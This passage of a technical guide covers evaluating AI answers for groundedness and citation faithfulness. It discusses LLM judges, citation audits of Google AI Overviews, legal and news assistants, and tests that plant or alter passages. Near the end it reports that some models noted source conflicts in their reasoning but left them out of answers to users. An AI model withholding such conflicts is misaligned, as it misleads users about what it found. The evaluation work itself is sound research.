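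The judges also flagged some answers that had avoided the planted error. A person reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found no genuine ones. Twenty-two of the answers contained a different, real error, two were flagged because of labeling mistakes, and one was unclear. Planted errors are useful for measuring sensitivity, but a team needs separately labeled, supported claims to measure specificity.

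Researchers have tried several ways to catch more errors, with mixed results:

- Splitting summaries into claims raised the average balanced accuracy of a small MiniCheck model from 63% to 69% in Tamber and colleagues' tests. It raised HHEM's by only about one point and lowered the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck's by two.
- Showing the judge human-labeled answers based on the same source text, a method called FaithJudge, raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench from 69% to 84%. The team needs labeled answers for every source it tests.
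- Bouke added a measure of how much less probable a sentence becomes when the software removes its source. This raised the AUC of the weaker judges by 0.03 to 0.07 but didn't improve the two strongest.

### Preference for the judge's own model family

Studies of open-ended writing have found that language models sometimes rate their own output more highly than other models'. A team that uses GPT both to answer questions and to judge the answers might therefore worry that its score is too high.

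Such a preference is hard to separate from real differences in quality. In Selvam and Ghosh's study, all three judges did worst on Grok's answers, so comparing Grok's verdicts on its own answers with its verdicts on GPT's would have confused bias with difficulty. The researchers therefore compared all three judges on the same answer. On average, the judge that had written the answer caught planted errors 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points less often to 1.7 points more often. Any general tendency for judges to overlook such errors in their own answers was therefore small.

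The separate results varied more. GPT and Grok each caught about 4 points fewer errors in their own answers than the other judges did, while Gemini caught 6 points more. But Gemini caught more errors in every model's answers, so most of this variation seems to reflect how strict each judge is. The study tested only one model from each company, so it can't rule out that other models favor their own answers.

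Farinas and colleagues also checked for self-preference after GPT-5.4 ranked its own answers first among those of seven models. They added judges from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen families, which also ranked GPT-5.4 first. GPT-5.4's lead of 0.067 points was smaller than the 0.08-point variation in scores between runs, so they could neither confirm nor rule out self-preference.

Using a judge from another model family is an inexpensive precaution, but judges from different companies can make the same mistakes. Thakur and colleagues had Llama 3.1 review the from-scratch cases on which GPT-4o and the human assessors disagreed. Llama's kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60, compared with 0.29 for the independent person. Adding more language models to a panel may therefore not correct a leniency they share, and only a comparison with human labels will reveal it.

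### Correcting the score for judge errors

If a team knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the true rate of unsupported claims from the rate that the judge reports. Let p be the true rate. The share of claims that the judge flags, q, includes the unsupported claims that it catches and the supported claims that it flags by mistake:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

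Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 12% of the shop's claims, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate of unsupported claims is (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.75, or about 9.3%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Out of 1,000 claims, about 93 are unsupported, and the judge catches 75 of them and misses 18. It also flags 45 supported claims, so more than a third of its 120 flags are false alarms, even though it wrongly flags only 5% of supported claims.

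The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the true specificity were 0.93, the estimate would fall to 6.8%, and at 0.97 it would rise to 11.7%. Even if the shop measured specificity on 400 independent supported claims, the margin of error would be about 2 points either way, so the shop should report a range. The sensitivity matters less here. A sensitivity of 0.70 would give 10.8%, and 0.90 would give 8.2%.

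If the judge flagged only 4% of claims, the formula would give a negative rate. A small negative result can happen by chance, but it can also mean that the judge has a lower false alarm rate on these claims than on the validation set. A judge's sensitivity and specificity depend on the documents, the kinds of error and the way the system writes, so a team can't take them from a public benchmark and apply them to its own product.

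For the same reason, one correction may not work for every system in a comparison. In the 2025 TREC results, the model judge raised one system's support score by 0.27 and another's by only 0.04. A team that compares two very different systems should check the judge on answers from both.

### A validation test that takes a few days

The shop can validate a judge with about 500 answers and two people who know its help pages:

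1. Write down the rule for what counts as support. Record the judge's model version, prompt and cutoff, and the way the software splits answers into claims. Adjust the prompt and cutoff on a separate batch of claims from different documents, because a judge tuned on the test claims will look better than it is.
2. Run two quick tests. First, repeat the random-passage test described earlier. Then take 50 supported claims and change one fact in their passages, such as "30 days" to "14 days". If the judge misses many of these, try another one before paying for human labels.
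3. Run the judge on about 2,000 claims from ordinary questions. Randomly select 120 of the claims it flagged and 300 of the claims it passed, and shuffle them together.
4. Have both people label all 420 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. At one to two minutes per claim, this takes each of them 7 to 14 hours.
5. Ask a third person to settle every claim on which the two people disagree or the judge differs from them. This person should see the possible labels without knowing who chose which. Record whether each disagreement came from a judge error, a human error or a gap in the rule.
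6. Calculate sensitivity and specificity, giving each group its proper weight.

The last step matters because flagged claims make up a far larger share of the sample than of ordinary traffic. Suppose the judge flagged 240 of the 2,000 claims and passed the other 1,760. People check 120 of the flagged claims and find that 75 are unsupported, which suggests that about 150 of all 240 are unsupported. They also check 300 of the passed claims and find that 6 are unsupported, which suggests about 35 of all 1,760.

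The shop's estimate is then 185 unsupported claims out of 2,000, or 9.3%. The judge flagged 150 of these 185, so its sensitivity is 0.81. It passed 1,725 of the 1,815 supported claims, so its specificity is 0.95. This batch needs no further correction, since the estimate comes from the human labels. The formula is for later batches that only the judge has scored.

The least certain number is the 6 out of 300. With a sample that small, the true share of unsupported claims among those the judge passed could plausibly be from 0.7% to 4.3%, so sensitivity could be between about 0.66 and 0.92. The range is wider if several claims come from the same answer. If the shop has time to label more claims, it should choose ones the judge passed.

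How good these results need to be depends on how the shop will use the judge. A sensitivity of 0.81 may be fine for comparing two prompts on the same questions. False alarms are a bigger problem if the judge blocks answers automatically, because 45 of every 120 flagged claims would accurately report the help pages. The shop should choose its minimum figures before it sees the results.

The shop should also keep the 420 labeled claims. When the provider updates the judge's model or someone edits the prompt, the shop can rerun the judge on those claims in minutes and see whether it has become more lenient or more strict.

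## Checking whether citations support what they are attached to

A groundedness judge compares each claim with everything the model received, but a reader who clicks the link after a sentence sees only one page and expects it to support that sentence. Suppose the refund answer cited passage 1 for its claim about the card. The claim would still pass a groundedness check, because passage 2 supports it, but a customer who opened passage 1 would find nothing about cards. A citation audit catches this error by testing each statement against its own citations.

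### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. It covers only statements that need evidence, so an evaluator leaves out remarks such as "Happy to help". Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

Suppose the shop's assistant now gives a slightly longer answer:

| Statement | Passages cited | Fully supported? | Correct citations |
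|---|---|---|---|
| You can return the headphones within 30 days for a full refund | 1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Return shipping is free | 1 | No | 0 of 1 |
| The refund goes to the card you paid with | 1 and 2 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| We send the full refund within five business days of receiving the item | 1 and 2 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| You can hand the headphones in at any of our stores | None | No | None |

Three of the five statements have full support, so citation recall is 0.6. Four of the six citations are correct, so citation precision is 0.67.

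Statements with two citations need a rule for deciding whether each citation is correct. The claim about the card cites both passages, but passage 2 is enough to support it and passage 1 doesn't mention cards, so the citation to passage 1 is wrong. For the claim about the full refund within five days, passage 1 states that the refund is full and passage 2 gives the deadline, so the claim needs both passages and both citations are correct. If two passages together don't fully support a statement, neither citation counts as correct.

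A report should give both measures, because a system can easily raise one while lowering the other. If the assistant cited both passages after all five statements, recall would stay at 0.6 but precision would fall to 0.4. If it kept only its first citation, precision would be perfect but recall would fall to 0.2.

Liu, Zhang and Liang introduced the two measures in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). Their annotators checked answers from four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, and found an average recall of 51.5% and precision of 74.5%. Answers that people rated more useful tended to have worse citations. That year, Gao, Yen and colleagues automated the measurement in a benchmark called ALCE, which uses an entailment classifier instead of annotators. On its open-ended questions, even the best systems lacked full citation support about half the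 time. Companies have long since replaced the models behind both sets of figures.

### Five ways for a citation to fail

Recall and precision don't show what went wrong. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists check four AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) contains examples of five different failures.

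| Failure | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Dead link | Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT gave Norway's broadcaster NRK plausible links to pages that did not exist | Open every link on the day of the answer |
| Wrong page | For a sentence about the election of Pope Francis, ChatGPT cited Wikipedia's article on Yle, a Finnish broadcaster | Compare the page's subject with the statement |
| Right page without the claim | Perplexity wrote that the German news service Tagesschau describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian, but the cited Tagesschau page does not | Search the whole page for the claim |
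| Contradicted claim | ChatGPT wrote that police reopened a murder case after a man's exoneration, but the cited BBC article says they did so during his appeal | Compare names, dates, numbers and the order of events |
| Uncited claim | Perplexity named five of Vladimir Putin's children without a source | Start from the answer's statements and look for those with no link |

Software can find most dead links, though an error message doesn't show whether the model invented the address, the publisher removed the page, or the site blocks automated visitors. The shop can prevent invented links by having the model write only passage numbers and using code to fill in the addresses, but the model could still choose the wrong number.

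When the cited page lacks the claim, the auditor should check the other pages that the answer cites. If one of them contains the claim, the model has misplaced a citation, and the statement may be correct. If none does, the model may have invented the claim. These two errors lower citation recall equally but need different fixes.

Uncited claims are easy to overlook because an auditor who works through a list of links will miss them, and they don't affect citation precision.

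Quotations are worth checking separately, because software can compare the quoted words with the page. The journalists found significant problems with quotations in 12% of the 1,053 news answers that contained a direct quotation. In one, Perplexity changed a union leader's words "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks.

### An audit of Google AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are short machine-written summaries with links that appear above the ordinary search results. Billions of people see them, and regulators in the European Union and Britain are examining them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports the largest independent check of their citations.

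For 40 days from March 13, 2026, the researchers' software collected the queries trending on Google in the United States and ran each one in a fresh browser. Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an overview. Questions produced one 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other queries. The software saved each overview and then the text of the pages the overview cited, typically about eight.

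A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into claims and replaced pronouns with names. It then received the claims with the full text of every cited page the software could read, and gave each claim one of five labels. It labeled 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews. The other 92 overviews contained no checkable claims or cited only social media, which the software didn't read.

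| Label | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear: a page directly supports the claim | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vague: the pages support it only loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars should end around 10:30 p.m.; one page gives that time for 2025 and another gives the usual length of the show |
| Ambiguous: the pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024; one page says 2023 |
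| Incorrect: a page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon; the pages say it only loops around it |
| Omitted: no page addresses the claim | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026; the pages name other sellers |

Xu and colleagues count the first two labels as support, which leaves 11.0% of claims unsupported. Rejecting vague support as well would raise that figure to 15.4%, while not blaming Google for disagreements between its sources would instead lower it to 9.6%.

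All claims were supported in 41.9% of the overviews. With about 13 claims per overview, that share would have been about 22% if errors were independent, so unsupported claims must cluster in some of the overviews. In 205 overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support.

The researchers found that source quality was largely unrelated to whether the sources supported the claims. Choosing better sources may not fix unsupported claims, since a model can misreport a reputable source too. On average, the sites cited in the overviews were more credible than those on the full first page of search results, but slightly less credible than the top three results.

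The audit's 11% figure doesn't measure citation recall. The judge compared each claim with all of an overview's cited pages, so a claim linked to the wrong page passed if another cited page supported it. The figure doesn't exactly measure groundedness either, because outsiders can't see everything that Google's model received.

### How firm the 11% is

Xu and colleagues checked both steps of their method by hand. For claim extraction, two annotators reviewed 1,379 claims from 100 overviews and found 24 faulty ones, for a precision of 98%. They also found 273 facts that the model had failed to extract, for a recall of 83%, so about one fact in six was never checked for support. If the missing facts lacked support twice as often as the others, the overall rate of unsupported facts would be about 13%.

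To test the judge's verdicts, the annotators relabeled 100 claims, 20 for each label. They agreed with the judge on 98, including all 60 of the ambiguous, incorrect and omitted claims. The judge's accuracy was 95.6% when weighted by how common each label is.

That figure is less certain than it looks because the annotators checked only 20 of the claims labeled "clear", which make up 84.6% of all claims. They found one error, so the true error rate for that label could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 25%. If 5% of the claims the judge accepted were unsupported, the headline rate would rise from 11% to about 15%. The errors could be milder, since labeling a claim "clear" when it deserved "vague" also counts as an error. The annotators also worked from the pages the judge had matched to each claim, so they may have missed evidence that the judge overlooked.

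Other problems probably make the 11% too high. The software skipped social media and video sites such as YouTube and Facebook, which accounted for about 14% of the cited links. A claim from a YouTube video would therefore count as omitted unless another page supported it. Of the 9,449 incorrect or omitted claims, 5,658 were in overviews that cited at least one such site. If the unread sites supported all of these claims, the unsupported rate would fall to about 5.3%.

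This assumption is very generous because it also excuses claims that a readable page contradicts. Excusing only the omitted claims in those overviews gives a rate of about 6.7%.

Pages can also change before the software reads them. In the Climate category, which consisted mostly of weather queries, only 48.2% of claims had support. An overview might correctly give the temperature at noon, and the cited forecast page might show a different number by evening. But Climate queries produced only 128 of the 7,583 overviews, so they probably account for less than one of the 11 points. Paywalls matter even less, since fewer than 1% of the cited pages had one.

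The unsupported rate on these queries was therefore probably not far below 5%, and it could have been above 11%. The queries were also trending ones, more than half of them about sports, so they don't represent everything people look up.

An auditor has to save the answer and its sources together, because someone who reruns the query next week to verify a complaint will almost certainly get an answer that cites a different set of pages. When the same query produced an overview on two different days, the set of cited pages was identical only 0.24% of the time.

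### Medical questions

A later study of the same product, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), reported much worse figures. In September 2026, the researchers put 3,611 health questions to Google. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians wrote a scoring guide for each question. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

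The researchers first compared the cited pages with the top five ordinary search results. Only 44.4% of those results also appeared among the overview's citations. The overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service. The pages they cited scored slightly lower on four of six criteria for trustworthy health pages, such as disclosure of funding.

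For grounding, the researchers treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and divided the 24,060 statements into four groups:

- 50.6% had citations that the researchers could check.
- 20.8% made a factual claim with no citation.
- 17.8% were headings or conversational text.
- 10.9% had at least one unreadable source, and none of the readable ones supported the statement.

An open classifier called HallOumi compared the checkable statements with their citations and classified 47.1% as supported. One statement it rejected was an overview's advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages gave.

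HallOumi turned out to be too strict. In a sample of 100 statements, human coders accepted 67 and HallOumi only 54. It recognized 76.1% of the statements that people considered supported and 90.9% of those they considered unsupported. Agnoli and colleagues corrected for this with the formula from the previous section, applied to supported statements:

(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

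About 57% of the checkable statements had support, with a 95% interval from 45% to 69%. The interval is wide because the correction uses only 100 human labels.

That 57% excludes uncited claims, which count against citation recall. Adding the 4,996 uncited factual statements to the 12,175 checkable ones gives a total of 17,171. Roughly 6,900 of these had support, so citation recall was about 40%.

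The gap between this study and the 11% audit has several possible causes.

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches, often short | Health questions, 44 words on average |
| Evidence for each claim | All readable pages that the overview cites | Only the pages cited for that statement |
| Unit | Single fact | Paragraph or bullet point |
| Judge | Prompted language model | Entailment classifier, corrected for its errors |
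| Unsupported | 11% of claims | About 43% of checkable statements |

The subject alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Health had the highest support rate of any category in the trending-search audit, at 94.8% of claims, although that figure came from only 74 overviews. The choice of evidence probably matters a lot, because only the medical study counts a misplaced citation as a failure. The questions matter too. An earlier evaluation of AI Overviews with HallOumi, cited by Agnoli and colleagues, found 67% support. Neither team scored the same overviews both ways, so nobody knows how much each difference contributes.

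The study also tested whether well-supported answers were better medical answers. GPT-4.1 graded each overview against the physicians' guide. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. They lost points mostly by leaving things out. They recommended care with the right urgency for 94.9% of emergency questions. The guide warned against specific inaccurate or harmful claims for 2,065 overviews, and 22.2% of those overviews made such a claim.

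How well an overview's statements were supported had almost no correlation (0.01) with its combined score for accuracy and completeness. The 327 overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them (40.4% and 39.2%). Overviews lacked citations more often for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%), though the gap was much smaller among short questions.

There may be no correlation between citation scores and medical accuracy in these results because Google's model writes the answer from its training and finds citations afterwards, but confirming that would take a different kind of test. Measurement error could also explain the result, since HallOumi disagreed with the human coders on 19 of 100 statements, and such errors tend to hide a real correlation. The result is still a reason not to use citation scores as a stand-in for medical accuracy.

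### Legal research tools

In law, citing a real case that doesn't support the claim can do more damage than citing one that doesn't exist. A lawyer who tries to open a nonexistent case will notice the problem, but has to read a real case to notice that it doesn't establish the stated rule.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues used this distinction in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They put about 200 legal questions to Lexis+ AI and to two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They scored each response for correctness and, separately, for its use of sources. A response was grounded if its key statements cited relevant legal documents that supported them, ungrounded if those statements had no citation, and misgrounded if they cited a source that didn't support them.

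The researchers used a different definition of hallucination from the one used here, counting any response that was false or misgrounded. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in about 17% of responses and Westlaw's tool in about 33%. GPT-4 without a legal database did so in about 43%, so retrieval helped but didn't solve the problem. LexisNexis had advertised linked citations free of hallucinations, but that claim can be true of a product that links only to real cases, even if some of them don't support the text.

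The tests date from 2024. Later ones have been more favorable, though none repeats the original measurement on the same products:

- In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues had law students complete legal tasks with a retrieval-based tool called Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with no AI. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced more.
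- Vals AI, an evaluation company, tested three legal research tools and ChatGPT on about 200 questions in October 2025. All four scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for lawyers. On the quality of their legal sources, the specialist tools averaged 76% and ChatGPT 70%. Neither Lexis nor Westlaw took part.

A law firm choosing a tool should run its own test and count misgrounded citations separately, because an overall score can hide them. It can start with 50 questions whose leading cases its lawyers already know, so they can check much faster whether a cited case supports the answer.

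### News answers

In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025), researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. More than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong. For Grok 3, 154 of 200 links led to an error page.

People still quote these figures, but they come from early 2025 models that have since been replaced. The test also measured whether a tool could identify an article from an excerpt. A tool that does this badly might still cite the right page when answering an ordinary question, because it has just retrieved that page.

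In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists then rated 2,709 responses without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated each response on five criteria, including accuracy and sourcing, as having no issues, some issues or significant issues.

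They found at least one significant issue in 45% of responses. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, ahead of accuracy at 20%. The assistants differed greatly in sourcing but hardly at all in accuracy:

| | Significant sourcing issues | Significant issues of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |

Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its responses. In 54%, the journalists found a sourcing claim that was wrong or impossible to verify. One response, for example, credited the Canadian broadcaster CBC News for statements about the Los Angeles fires but linked to five other sites.

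The wording of the prompts may have contributed. The broadcasters began each question with a request to use their own material where possible, and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without finding its articles. Readers who leave out that request might see fewer false credits. The 31% can't be compared directly with the 11% for AI Overviews, because the 31% is a share of whole responses and the 11% is a share of single claims.

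The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between its own two rounds, the share of responses with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant sourcing issues fell from 27% to 10% for Copilot but stayed at about 47% for Gemini. The trend is encouraging but uncertain, because the second round had only 237 responses, used free versions of some assistants that the BBC had previously tested in paid versions, and probably included fewer fast-moving stories.

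The broadcasters' numbers are more than a year old, although the EBU was still quoting them in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Such studies are hard to update partly because people check the responses by hand, which took some journalists several hours for a single response.

In a more recent audit, NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites, examined the sources cited in 168 answers by seven chatbots to questions about the 2026 US elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that looks like a local newspaper, and only one answer disclosed this. An answer that accurately repeats such a site could have perfect citation recall and precision. Anyone auditing a system that searches the open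 web should therefore rate the cited sites separately from how well they support the answer.

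## Testing whether the answer really came from the sources

Even a citation that passes an audit may lack causal faithfulness, because the model may have recalled the claim from training and attached the passage afterwards. Testers check for this by changing the passages and seeing whether the answer changes.

Khan and Bhuyan show that a model can change its citation without changing its answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer to the end of another retrieved passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

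### When support is not enough

Causal faithfulness matters most when documents change, as when the shop switches from card refunds to store credit. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context was least persuasive on facts that change over time or are in dispute, so the risk of an outdated answer may be greatest for the facts that need updating.

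Whether an answer really came from its cited source also matters for audit trails. A bank may keep citations as a record of which document led to each answer. If the bank later withdraws a faulty document, it will search for the answers that cited that document, and the search will be unreliable if the model attached citations after writing the answers. Some users also rely on a citation because they can't easily check it. Wallat and colleagues point to law and medicine, where the documents are so complex that it is difficult to judge whether they support an answer.

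The opposing view is that readers only need the cited source to support the answer. A customer who opens passage 2 and finds the refund rule has the evidence, however the model produced the sentence. People also write from memory and look up a reference afterwards, and few would object if the reference is right.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to write it. Corroboration is enough for a customer checking one answer. The shop also needs to know which sources caused the answer, because it has to predict what the assistant will say after the next policy change. It can test this on a sample of questions.

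### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite its sources. They took a short cited phrase from an answer, typically two to four tokens, appended it to a different document, and ran the question again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was random, 57% when the model had rated it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

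The paper's abstract describes this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The figure comes only from tests with a planted phrase, so it doesn't mean that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment in September 2026 and added a control. They measured how often the model cited a passage with the planted words and subtracted how often it cited the same passage without them. Planting the words in a relevant but uncited passage caused the citation to move there for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on RAGTruth's web passages.

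The control was essential for interpreting the results for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in the answer. The model cited these passages 79% to 90% of the time with planted words, but it cited them 100% of the time without planted words because the researchers had chosen passages that it already cited. When they counted only citations attached to the claim in question, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

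They also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse on RAGTruth. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't seem to make a model's citations more faithful.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation for these results. After planting, the words are in the passage, so a model told to answer from the passages could be following its instructions when it cites that one. The researchers didn't read a sample of cases to see how often this applies. The test also changes only which passage the model cites, so it doesn't show whether the name "Heath Ledger" came from the article or from training. To find that out, a tester has to remove or change the information itself.

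### Removing a passage

The simplest test deletes the passage and checks whether the claim survives:

1. Run the question 20 times with the original passages and count how often the claim appears.
2. Delete the passage that supports the claim, along with any other passage that contains the same fact.
3. Run the question 20 more times with the same instructions and settings.
4. Compare the two counts.

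Suppose the card claim appears in 19 of the 20 original answers. If it still appears in 17 after the shop deletes passage 2, the model can produce it without the passage. If it appears in only one, the claim depends on the passage.

Neither result is conclusive. A claim that remains after the deletion may have originally come from the passage, with the model using memory only once the passage was gone. A claim that disappears may still have come from memory, because a model instructed to decline when the passages lack an answer may reply "I don't know" even if it could state the refund rule without them. Deleting text also shortens the prompt and moves the other passages, which can change an answer by itself. Replacing the deleted passage with an unrelated one of similar length reduces that problem.

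### Changing a fact in a passage

Replacement gives clearer results because the answer shows which source the value came from. The shop could change the return window on its help page from 30 days to 45. Since 30 days is a common return window, a model that relies on its training may well output 30 days.

1. Ask the question without any passages, and record the model's own answer.
2. Make two copies of the passage that differ in one fact, such as 45 days in one and 52 in the other.
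3. Ask the same question with each copy.
4. Record whether the answer gives the copy's value, the model's own value or neither, and whether it mentions a conflict.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) uses paired copies of this kind, each with a different invented value. If the assistant answers 45 with one copy and 52 with the other, the number almost certainly came from the passage. *MemoReason* (2026) extends the idea to whole documents, with factual and fictitious versions made from the same template so that neither is harder to read.

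The altered passage has to be consistent. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two older studies. In one, researchers changed only a name in a passage, and models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. In the other, the false passages were fluent and written for the purpose, and models followed them about 96% of the time. If the shop changes "30 days" to "45 days", it should also change any worked example that gives a return date.

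Whether a model follows an altered document also depends on the size of the change. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions, first without a document and then with documents containing errors of different sizes. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It followed the document when the stated dose was 30 or 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the stated dose was 300 mg. Testing only 45 mg or only 300 mg would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model follows its sources.

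When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it repeated the document's error 61% of the time. Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. When only the document was right, both models used it about 90% of the time. These models are from 2024, but the study's design is still useful because it tests both kinds of conflict. If a test included only wrong documents, a model that ignored every document would score very well.

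Software should score the answers by looking for the expected values. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found that a language model used as a judge can be swayed by its own knowledge when that knowledge conflicts with an answer, so they switched to multiple-choice questions.

### Deciding what the model should do with a false passage

An assistant that reads the altered help page and answers "45 days" is faithful to its source but factually wrong. Whether that counts as a pass depends on the product, so the team has to write down the desired behavior before it runs the test.

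| Product | Desired response when a passage conflicts with the model's memory |
|---|---|
| Assistant for a company's own policies | Give the passage's value |
| Medical assistant that searches the web | Report the passage's value and warn about the conflict |
| Fact-checking tool | Reject the false value and explain why |

Instructions strongly affect which of these a model does. Jeripity Venkata gave five models 100 questions, mostly about films and other creative works, each with a sentence stating a false answer. One prompt told the model to use only the document. The other warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge.

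| Model | Followed the false document when told to use only it | Followed it when told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 71% |

In a larger test with 450 questions and no instruction either way, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini followed the false sentence about 98% of the time. The models had answered only 40% to 62% of these questions correctly on their own, so they often had no correct memory for the sentence to contradict. That doesn't fully explain the result, because when another version of the prompt reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it still switched to the false one on 98% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

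The models followed the false sentence less often when they had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation. In that case, GPT-5.5 followed it 84% of the time, ranging from 95% for obscure subjects to 71% for well-known ones. Teams that build chatbots should therefore run replacement tests in the middle of conversations as well as on single questions.

In tests by Sun and colleagues, instructions worked less well than the table suggests. They tested each model on facts about which it had given consistent answers, and used whole passages. When they told GPT-5.2 to rely only on the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with passages that contradicted its memory implausibly than with passages that agreed with it. When they told it to use only its own knowledge, a plausible false passage cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. The two studies differ in models, questions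 and scoring, but one-sentence documents may make instructions look more effective than they would be with real pages.

If a product is supposed to warn about conflicts, its evaluation needs to count those warnings separately. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, November 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro by taking questions that all five could answer reliably and adding documents that argued for a wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions, the models usually adopted the wrong answer, except on an older benchmark whose false claims were easy to spot. Only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict.

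The models were least likely to warn users about the errors users would find hardest to notice. In more realistic writing tasks, almost all responses flagged the least plausible documents, but only about a quarter flagged the most plausible ones. On the multiple-choice questions, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user, so testers should count only warnings in the visible answer. Luo and colleagues used no system prompt, and an instruction to report conflicts might lead to more warnings.

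### Scoring every source with ContextCite

Deleting passages one at a time takes a lot of computation when the context is long. ContextCite, a method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, instead removes many random combinations of sources and estimates each source's contribution from the results. A source is usually a single sentence, but it can be a whole passage.

The software keeps the model's original answer fixed. For each combination, it measures the probability that the model would write the same statement again, given the sources that remain. Let vᵢ be 1 if source i is present and 0 if it is missing, and let f(v) be the probability of the statement. ContextCite fits a linear model:

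log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The left side is the logit, which converts a probability between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value and so suits a linear model better. The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of source i. To find the weights, the software uses LASSO, a form of regression that minimizes the mean squared error plus λ × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|). The penalty sets the weights of most irrelevant sources to exactly zero. A larger λ sets more weights to zero, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses λ = 0.01.

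This example uses the phrase "the card you paid with" from the refund answer, with the two help-page passages as the sources. The probabilities are invented.

| Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Probability of the phrase | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.92 | 2.44 |
| Missing | Present | 0.88 | 1.99 |
| Present | Missing | 0.26 | −1.05 |
| Missing | Missing | 0.18 | −1.52 |

Passage 2's weight is the average logit when it is present minus the average when it is missing, or 2.22 − (−1.28) = 3.5. Passage 1's weight, calculated the same way, is about 0.5. The LASSO penalty would shrink both slightly. The phrase therefore depends mainly on passage 2.

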